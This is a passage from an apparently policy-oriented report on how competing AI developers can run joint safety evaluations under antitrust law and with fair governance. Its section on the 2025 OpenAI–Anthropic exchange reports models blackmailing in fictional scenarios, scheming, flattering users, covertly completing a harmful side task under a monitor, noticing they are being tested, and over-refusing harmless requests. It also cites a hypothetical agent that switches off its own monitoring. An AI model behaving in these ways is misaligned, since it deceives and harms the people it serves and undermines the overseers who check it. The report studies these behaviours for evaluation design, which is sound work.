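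On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, as the Mercatus Center notes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to aicentral, the agencies had issued no replacement by July, two months after the comment period closed. Restoring the old zones would probably do little for the leading developers, which are too few and too large to qualify.

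The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which appears in the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements*, explains that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A body could model its incident reports on this kind of sharing. But Mondaq warns that the statement doesn't necessarily resolve questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

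Companies can get a more specific answer by requesting a review letter. They describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable letter states only the department's current intention, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided this route because a refusal to answer could leave them more uncertain than before. A convener can reduce that risk by submitting a draft agreement and asking about one joint test, rather than everything a body like SAFA might do in the future.

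The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection by guaranteeing that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies, they can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, which would cut the $30 million in the earlier example to $10 million. Joint development of tests probably qualifies, but an informal exchange may not, because members need a contract. Fladgate reports that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which would presumably meet that condition. The Act also protects organisations that develop standards by an open and balanced process, but not the companies taking part. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes existing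 safe harbours as only partial protection for a slowdown. Felstead proposes an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

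Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks used it as a model for a bill on AI, the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies share information in good faith about severe risks, such as weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model without waiting for approval, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), names the FMF among the bodies through which companies could coordinate.

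The protection applies only if safety is the exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part" of the activity, and a company that relies on the exemption has to prove this in court. Companies that receive information must have internal controls against using it for anything else. The attorney general could still seek to stop a joint delay by showing that it would probably increase the overall risk, perhaps because it lets a less careful developer take the lead. The bill doesn't explicitly mention standards, so a common threshold would be protected only if it counted as shared information or as an agreed limit on release. A test for ordinary consumer harms might not qualify.

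Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to attach the proposed AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating that bill in early November, so anyone planning a meeting can't assume the exemption will pass.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is already in force and offers strong protection, but it requires much more government involvement. The president has to initiate the agreement, and the attorney general must then find that it is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive plan would work. The Trump administration has used this route for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Meetings are normally open to the public, which would suit debates on standards better than discussions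 of unfixed weaknesses. The White House accord is not an agreement of this kind, so its signatories shouldn't treat the president's encouragement as immunity.

### How EU law differs

EU law covers more exchanges of information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission doesn't have to prove a formal agreement, only a "concerted practice", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation. If one developer reveals its launch date at a meeting and the others listen without objecting, EU courts may presume that they took the date into account.

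An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A separate exemption covers joint research, but competitors with a combined market share above 25 per cent generally can't rely on it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that she would invite developers to discuss how the EU could support a slower pace, but that invitation doesn't exempt them from competition law. A body with members that sell in Europe should follow the stricter rule on information everywhere.

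### What a facilitator does in practice

The facilitator starts with a written agenda that gives a safety purpose for each item. An antitrust lawyer should read it before the members do and remove anything that could lead to discussion of prices, customers, costs, launch dates or hiring. The body should employ this lawyer itself, because a member's lawyer has a duty to that member. Members can also bring their own lawyers.

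The lawyer also attends the meeting and can stop it. If someone remarks that their company is launching in March anyway, the facilitator should object, stop the discussion, and have the objection recorded in the minutes. If the speaker continues, everyone should leave. Staying silent could later look like agreement, so this is worth doing even if it seems fussy between people who know each other well.

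Some sensitive figures, such as how much members spend on testing, are useful in combined form. An outside accountant can collect them and publish only an average, but an average hides little in a small group. With two contributors, each can work out the other's figure exactly, and with three, each can work out the average of the other two. American guidance for health care, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, accepted surveys that had at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25 per cent of the data, and used figures more than three months old. SAFA's three founders couldn't meet that standard, so they would do better to publish broad ranges or nothing. Averaging doesn't suit serious safety findings, because it would hide which model has the problem.

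Companies that test each other's unreleased models need separate teams to do it. Members of these teams shouldn't help to plan their own company's products, prices or launches during the test or for some months afterwards. They can tell colleagues about a dangerous behavior, but not about the model's speed, design or expected release date. If a small developer has too few specialists to form a separate team, a third-party evaluator can do the testing for it. The facilitator should also ask about shareholdings. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, for example, so information that reaches one may interest the other.

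When a test reveals a danger, the facilitator sends the finding to the developer and to any member whose models may share the fault. Each company then decides independently what to do. In the earlier example of an agent that switched off its monitoring, the four developers could adopt a general rule for publishing results, but they shouldn't negotiate whether the launch goes ahead. If they believe that only a joint delay would be safe, the facilitator should pause the meeting and contact the Justice Department before anyone agrees to one. The lawyer can draft the request to the department when the body is founded, leaving blanks for the model and the danger, so it can go out the same day.

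## Running discussions among unequal members

After a lawyer clears the topics for a meeting, the members have to agree on how to discuss them and how to decide. Most procedural rules help some members more than others, even if they apply to everyone equally.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is a useful comparison because it publishes its procedures and employees of rival companies have worked under them for decades. It has no member companies; people take part as individuals, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. A large company therefore has no greater formal say than a small one, though it can send more people.

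### Who sets the agenda and who writes the draft

If the staff put every proposal on the agenda, companies with large policy teams benefit because they can submit the most. If the chair alone chooses the items, whoever talks to the chair most often benefits. Bradner's *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) limits both advantages. Each group needs an approved charter, which restricts what it can take up, and the chair circulates an agenda that lists the topics, the time for each and the documents to read beforehand. A shared evaluation body could also guarantee each member a slot in turn. Circulating the agenda early helps small developers most, since they have to choose which meetings to prepare for, but it disadvantages a company that wants a quick decision before a launch.

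The editor who writes the draft also has to turn vague agreements into exact wording. If members who disagree about the number of runs settle on "enough to detect rare failures", the editor picks the figure, and anyone who dislikes it has to argue for a change. Under Bradner's guidelines, the editor must make the draft reflect what the group decided, and the chair and editor are normally different people. Staff could write the drafts instead, but if they have never run an evaluation, they will probably borrow from whichever company sends the most usable text. Two editors from companies of different sizes would be safer.

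The IETF also protects people who miss a meeting. If attendees decide something that hasn't been discussed on the mailing list, the group must review it there. An evaluation body could give absent members a week to object.

### How members decide

In this invented example, six companies have 45, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the votes, in proportion to what they pay. For each company, the other five can split between yes and no in 32 ways. The table shows the number of these splits in which the company's vote decides the result.

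| Rule | Largest company | Each of the middle three | Each of the smallest two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, four needed to pass | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted votes, more than half needed | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone must agree | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 45 per cent of the votes, the largest company almost always decides the outcome. It needs only one of the middle three to win a vote, while the other five must all vote together to defeat it. The company that pays 20 per cent of the costs has no more influence than the one that pays 10. Weighted voting therefore gives the largest company more influence than its share of the costs would suggest.

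If each member of a six-company body has one vote, small companies gain influence, and four of them could impose a test that only the other two have to pay for. Requiring full consensus prevents this by giving every member a veto, but a veto is most useful to members who prefer the status quo. In a new body with no standards, those are the companies that don't want any. The founders can change this by choosing what happens when talks fail. If last year's test stays in force until members agree on a new one, a company can no longer avoid testing by blocking a decision.

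The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which the chair judges. Bradner notes that 51 per cent support isn't enough. Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a group has to address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. A hundred people in favor and five against may not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. This helps a small developer with a good technical argument and reduces what a large one gains by sending more people.

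Rough consensus gives the chair a lot of power. It also works less well for questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear, because members can't settle these by calculation as they can the question of how often a test would miss a rare fault. It is probably best to use rough consensus for test methods and a two-thirds vote for budgets and admissions. Under any rule, a company shouldn't vote on a finding about its own model.

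### Recording dissent and hearing appeals

Published dissent helps members who lost the argument and outsiders who want to know how solid an agreement is, but companies that want to present a united front dislike it. When an IETF group finishes a document, the person who passes it on for approval has to state whether anyone has threatened to appeal or is extremely unhappy with it. An evaluation body could let any member attach a one-page dissent to a standard, after a check for confidential details. Small developers that rent computing power from a larger member may want to dissent anonymously, though readers then can't judge their motives.

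Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996) describes how to appeal a working group's decision. A person who objects goes first to the group's chair, then to the director responsible for that area, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Each appeal must come within two months of the decision. The Board can annul a steering group decision and send the matter back, but it can't substitute its own decision.

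Appeals protect weak members only if they are cheap. A company with many lawyers can also use appeals to delay a rule it dislikes, and a two-month delay matters when new models arrive weeks apart. An evaluation body could allow ten days for an appeal, keep the decision in force during that time, and have a panel from outside the member companies hear the case.

### Steering without winning a vote

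Purdy's *A Framework for Assessing Power in Collaborative Governance Processes* (2012) distinguishes three sources of power. Authority is a recognised right to decide or act. Resources include money, staff and knowledge. Legitimacy, which Purdy calls "discursive", is the ability to speak for an issue and be believed. A member can use each of them to influence who takes part, how the process works and what people discuss. These are hypothetical examples for AI developers:

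| Source of power | Who takes part | How the process works | What people discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A founder decides whom to invite | A founder names the chair | A company refuses to submit its model for one kind of test |
| Resources | A company pays for certain experts to attend | A company hosts the testing system and controls the accounts | A company supplies the only complete draft |
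| Legitimacy | A respected laboratory vouches for a newcomer | Its researchers call outside observers unnecessary | They dismiss a danger as speculative |

None of these requires a vote, and some are hard to object to. If a company offers a secure testing system for free, refusing it seems ungrateful, but that company might then be able to see when its rivals log in. A convener could fill in the table with real names every six months, because power changes as people interact, and Purdy acknowledges that a static picture can't capture this.

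### Whether to correct an imbalance

Ansell, Doberstein and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding inclusion in collaborative governance*, took 39 cases from a databank and looked for combinations of conditions that went together with high inclusion, meaning that most of the relevant and affected parties took part. Only 21 cases had enough data for this analysis, and the published percentages imply that 13 of those were inclusive.

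In seven of the 13, participants met regularly, tried to align their interests and worked on problems together, and the forum's purpose favored wide participation. In another four, participants aligned their interests and solved problems together, and inclusion was high even though the core participants hadn't trusted each other at the start. Where participants didn't feel dependent on one another, alignment was associated with joint fact-finding and a leader who was good at bringing people together. A focus on solving problems was associated with joint fact-finding, skilled mediation and shared knowledge.

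This is encouraging for AI developers, who may neither trust nor feel dependent on each other. Before debating a danger threshold, for example, they could all run the same small test and review the results together. But 13 inclusive cases are very few, and broad participation doesn't necessarily produce a good decision. The finding is also partly circular, because one of the conditions was whether the process tried to align interests among "all actors", which is hard to do if some are missing. When Ansell and colleagues read the full set of cases, they found that inclusion very often fell after a change in government, institutions or funding, which no facilitator can prevent.

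Other researchers doubt that a leader should try to balance power. Hafer, Ran and Hossain (2022), in *Rethinking Perspectives of Power in Collaborative Governance*, reviewed 51 articles and found that 41 treated power mainly as a resource or as domination. They argue that these views encourage the assumptions that imbalance is harmful and that managers should correct it. Citing a 2018 article by Ran and Qi, they say an unequal collaboration can succeed if its members expect to benefit or share the same goals. Emergency services, for instance, work better under temporary central control. A manager who strengthens one party is also using power, which can harm others and make the process look less legitimate.

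That last point is a good reason to write the remedies into the rules before anyone knows whom they will help. A chair who quietly gives small developers more time will look biased, but one who enforces a speaking limit that everyone accepted will not. The argument that unequal partners can both be satisfied is weaker here, because much of the harm from a bad safety test would fall on people outside the discussion. A body can tolerate inequality in who pays or who leads a project, but it should correct inequality that stops a member from reporting a danger.

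### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows what independent chairs can and can't do. Companies can choose to use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Unlike an industry body, the code was started by a public authority and has legal backing.

The process opened on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting attended by nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The Commission says more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

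Companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission announced that these would follow Chatham House rules, which let participants share what they heard but not who said it. It also promised minutes to everyone in the wider process, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never arrived. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

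Everyone else took part in working groups and large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or comment during meetings. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before the document under discussion was released. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant recalls officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

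Google also complained, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because developers were a small minority in the large meetings but had much better access to the people writing the text.

The treatment of discrimination is the clearest example of a change that companies wanted. The second draft separated risks that developers had to assess from risks they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional group, which suggests that they coordinated or copied a common source. The third draft made the change. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that developers could then withhold information from the businesses building on their models if it concerned optional risks the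 developers hadn't selected. The chairs may have had legal reasons for the change, so the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused it.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so its account is one-sided. But the Commission itself announced the separate workshops, and complaints continued as the code neared completion. In a June 2025 opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates found it too deferential to companies.

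The consultants who supported the AI Office also caused a dispute. They prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One had won a Microsoft partner award, and another had several large technology companies as paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Even so, an evaluation body should check the people who summarise comments as carefully as it checks the chair, because a drafter with hundreds of submissions may read only the summary.

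The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

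Getting most leading developers to sign was an achievement, but the need for their signatures gave them leverage. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign. A neutral chair can't remove that pressure. An industry body would face even more of it, since a company that rejects its rules may have no law to comply with instead.

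Appeals were another weak point. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt developers from updating information on energy use in some circumstances, although the AI Act requires them to. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. An appeals panel that can send back a single clause would avoid this problem.

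Companies kept a forum of their own after the drafting ended. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, describes a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The group may consult outsiders but doesn't include them as members. The AI Office publishes summaries of the group's meetings, which is helpful because interpretation can weaken a rule as much as redrafting can.

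### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and small wins

The FMF's information-sharing agreement had a much less ambitious start. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff first arranged briefings on findings that members had already published, such as Anthropic's discovery of ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Company experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what members could share. All member companies had signed the agreement by 28 March 2025.

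The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the shared information, all for safety or security. For example, if Microsoft reports a prompt that defeats its safeguards, Google can test its own models against the prompt and train them to resist it, but can't use the report for unrelated product improvements.

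The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared all three kinds of information. The material ranged from collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) to improved safety protocols. The FMF also used this material to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

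Members first discussed published findings, then exchanged confidential ones, and then made something together, which fits Ansell and Gash's idea that small early successes build trust. But the FMF is reporting on its own work, and it gives no figures for how much each company shared or how quickly, so five members could be learning from one that does most of the sharing. The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the FMF enforces it.

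Another, simpler explanation is that sharing a jailbreak reveals little about future products and helps everyone, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Legal protection may have mattered more than trust. If trust did grow, it didn't lead all six members to attempt something harder together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned SAFA as a separate body, while Meta helped to design the White House accord.

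The agreement is therefore good evidence that rivals can share safety information, but weak evidence that sharing it prepares them to judge one another's models. A convener could test whether it does by recording how many reports each member sends, how quickly, and how many concern its own failures. If trust is growing, members should report more of their own failures over time. It would be a bad sign if they kept sending only information about outside attackers.

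### Whether the public should have seats

The main argument for including civil society is that many of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither its customers nor its developers. Groups that represent them may notice risks that companies overlook or would prefer to treat as optional, as in the dispute over discrimination. These groups can also tell outsiders when a process goes wrong.

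But companies will share less if they fear a report could bring bad publicity or legal trouble. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust, though its members would also benefit from less scrutiny. People could also misuse details of how to defeat a safeguard. According to research that Ansell and colleagues cite, larger groups are harder to manage, and wide participation can add vetoes and weaken agreements to what every member will accept. It is also unclear who can speak for the public, since a children's charity and a biosecurity institute would want different tests.

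Some campaigners are wary of taking seats for the opposite reason. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the EU process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them, though one worried that their presence let officials "rubber stamp" the result. A single seat without a vote, staff or advance documents would probably give a body more credibility than it deserves.

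Outsiders should have seats at meetings where members decide which dangers to test for, how much risk is acceptable and when to publish, but they don't need to attend meetings where members share unfixed weaknesses. Those seats should come with a vote, pay for preparation time and the right to publish a dissent. Two or three outside groups with different concerns would be better than one, and they should choose their own representatives.

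### Signs of capture

A process is captured when it serves the interests of the members it is supposed to check. Industry dominance on a committee is a warning sign, and *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) makes this complaint about European standards bodies for AI. But a headcount can't establish whether a process is captured, because much of the expertise is in the companies. Changes in the text and in people's behavior are better evidence, although each may have an innocent explanation.

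| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements become options between drafts | The original test didn't work | Whether anyone recorded a technical reason |
| A company's private wording appears in the standard | It was the clearest proposal | Whether the editors saw alternatives |
| Minutes of separate meetings don't appear | The staff are overworked | Whether minutes of open meetings are also late |
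| Critics get a hearing only when the text is almost final | The schedule slipped | When the companies had theirs |
| No decision ever goes against the largest member | Its proposals were good | What happened to objections from smaller members |
| Small members stop objecting | They are satisfied | What they say in a private interview with an outsider |

Once a year, the body should ask someone with no ties to its members to choose three provisions and trace each from the first draft to the final text. That person needs access to every submission and to the minutes of every separate meeting, and should publish the findings without asking the members for approval.

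## Designing and running a joint test

Small technical choices can decide which model looks safer, so a joint test can be unfair even when the discussions behind it were fair. The two main kinds of joint test are cross-evaluations, in which developers run their own tests on each other's models, and common tests, in which one organisation gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a cross-evaluation in 2025 and were fairly open about its weaknesses in their reports.

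### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their in-house tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, helped facilitate the exercise.

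Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. They reached each other's models through APIs, the interfaces programmers use to send requests to a model, and relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both wanted to know what the models might try to do in difficult situations, rather than how often such situations arise in real life.

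In Anthropic's most labor-intensive test, a version of Claude simulated users and created scenarios for the model under examination. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the conversations, normally without being told which model had taken part. OpenAI's tests included 13 staged tasks, designed with Apollo, in which a model could gain something by breaking a rule or lying. OpenAI ran each task 100 times.

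| Behavior | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or the two Claude models |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1 per cent |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent, in a modified version of the scenario |
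| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more false statements |
| Scheming in the 13 staged tasks | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the two companies |

Anthropic found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned, though all of them behaved worryingly in some simulations. Every model except o3 was also sycophantic at times, agreeing with users or flattering them too much. In the worst cases, models started to encourage users who seemed to have delusions.

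The rankings depended on the test. In most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. But o3 had no advantage over the Claude 4 models when Anthropic's second automated auditor, which chose its own approaches, ran 50 investigations of each model. Both companies warned readers against using the results for precise comparisons.

All six models are now out of date. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and by November 2026 its models had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. The 2025 figures therefore shouldn't influence anyone's view of which company's current models are safer, but they are still useful as evidence about how to run a joint test.

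### Agreeing on the risk and choosing the tests

Before choosing tests, members should write down what they want to find out. A strong member could push for a risk that its own models handle well, or keep the wording vague enough to claim success afterwards. "Cyber misuse", for instance, could mean explaining how an attack works or carrying one out. To prevent this, the facilitator can ask each member to write down privately what result would alarm it, then turn the answers into a claim that a test could disprove. For example, the claim might be that an agent that can switch off its own monitoring will do so in fewer than 1 in 200 runs.

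Choosing the tests is harder, because developers usually build tests around the weaknesses of their own models. OpenAI based its test of conflicting instructions on conversations in which human testers had found ways to mislead particular models, including its own. It replayed those conversations to Claude, which did very well but may have had other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind.

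A test of this kind can make a rival's model look safer than it is. It can also make the rival's model look less safe by comparison, if the developer that offers the test has already trained its own model to fix the problems the test revealed. A strong member could exploit this by offering only tests that its latest model passes.

The facilitator can ask each member to contribute the same number of tests, have an outsider write some more, and report the scores by source, because a single average would hide any advantage a company has on its own tests. For example, a company probably had such an advantage if its model passes 95 per cent of the company's tests and 80 per cent of everyone else's, while rivals' models pass about 85 per cent of both.

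Members also need to agree on how to combine the results. Suppose one model schemes in every run of one staged task and never in the other 12, while another schemes in about 8 per cent of runs on every task. Both average about 8 per cent, but the first has one serious fault that its developer can investigate, and the second has a mild fault everywhere. OpenAI dealt with this by also reporting how many tasks fell below certain rates. Members should choose the method before they see any scores, since afterwards each will prefer whichever favors its own model.

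### Fixing the model version and the access

A company could submit a version of its model that customers never get. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Meta got that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. The website's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

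The facilitator should record the exact model version before testing and forbid changes until the end. If the model is already on sale, someone can also buy access through an ordinary account and repeat a few dozen tasks. The answers won't match word for word, but a large difference in behavior would justify asking for an explanation.

Safeguards need the same care. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some filters to examine how the models themselves behaved, but customers normally use the models with those filters on. Bowman and colleagues point out that external safeguards might have blocked many of the harmful uses they found. A company with good filters would want them on during the test, while one with a well-behaved model and weak filters would want them off. The simplest solution is to test every model both ways and publish both results.

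Testers may also have unequal access. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it in its report. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required a model's private reasoning. It also had to leave out o3-pro, a more powerful OpenAI model, because Anthropic's testing software didn't work well with the interface that model required. If one company withholds something that the others provide, the facilitator should drop the tests that depend on it or note the gap next to the scores.

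A developer can also lose access to its partner's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025, the month the results came out. OpenAI had allegedly broken the terms of service when its programmers used Claude while building new GPT models. The testing had finished by then, but a similar dispute could end a future test early. A written agreement should keep commercial disputes separate from the test and guarantee access until the last rerun is complete.

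### Setting the prompts, tools and effort

The prompts and tools around a model can affect its score as much as the model does. Anthropic used software built and optimized for Claude, which required models to request tools in ordinary text with special tags. OpenAI's models normally use a dedicated mechanism for this. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own set-up. They think the problem had little effect on the misuse and sycophancy results, but made the more complex deception tests hard to interpret.

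In Anthropic's sabotage test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. But the test software didn't save the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a particular disadvantage. Anthropic concluded that most of the difference came from how well each model could work with the software, rather than from any special skill at hiding the harmful task.

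Giving every model the same set-up doesn't solve the problem, because it can remove protections that real customers could use. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate set of instructions that takes priority over the user's. OpenAI left it out of the main results because Claude had no equivalent. In one test, a model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, both higher than without it.

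Government testers have had similar trouble. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public testing bodies from several countries and the EU, has run a series of joint exercises. In a November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, multilingual ability and hallucinations. The pilot was mainly meant to show how separate teams can test the same model in comparable ways, since even small differences in method can change a score.

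The second exercise, which Singapore led, covered two models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the automated grader, so a score could depend on whether a person or the automated grader assigned it. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The organisers said they cared more about the method than about the models' scores. The cybersecurity results changed with settings such as how much text an agent could produce and how many attempts it had.

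The number of attempts matters a lot in tests for misuse, because a real attacker can try again. In November 2026, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 51 per cent of the time against Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show how testing only one attempt can make a safeguard look stronger than it would be against a patient attacker.

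A strong member can ask for whatever limit on attempts suits it. It will want few attempts if its own model is safe at first but fails after repeated tries, and it may want many if it is testing a rival's model. The facilitator should have members choose the limit from a description of a realistic attacker or user, before anyone knows the scores. Each model should then run once in the common set-up and once in the set-up its developer recommends. A big gap between the two results would suggest that the common set-up is causing some of the failures.

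### Running and grading the test

Someone other than the company whose model is under test should start the runs and keep the complete logs. Otherwise the company could stop a bad run early, blame a technical fault and repeat it. Crashes do happen, so the plan should define what counts as a fault. The tester should log every repeated run and why it was repeated.

Grading errors can easily skew the results of a joint test. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions and about 20 variations of each, so it relied on an automated grader. When its staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they found many grader errors. The grader made more errors on Claude models because they often redirected a request politely instead of refusing outright. OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

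If a grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of one model's safe answers and 5 per cent of another's, the second model will look about 4 points worse even if both are equally safe. OpenAI deserves credit for correcting an error that favored its own models. A less careful company might recheck only its own models' failures, which could raise its score but never lower it. To avoid this, human reviewers should read the same number of passes and failures for every model, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

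Models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI found cases in which Opus 4 and o3 wrote in their reasoning that a scenario might be a test. Good behavior in such cases may not carry over to real use. A member that has seen the scenarios could also train its model to recognize them, perhaps by accident if they end up in its training data. The tester should report how often each model mentions being tested, and keep some scenarios secret from all the developers.

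### When one company gets more tries

Companies can also gain an advantage by entering more models than their rivals. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking.

Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and then release only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it launched Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related automated test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the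 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited.

Entering more versions of a model raises a company's best score through luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 versions, each with a true pass rate of 50%, in a test with 625 questions. Each score has a standard error, which measures how much it typically varies by luck, of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true level.

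| Versions entered | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
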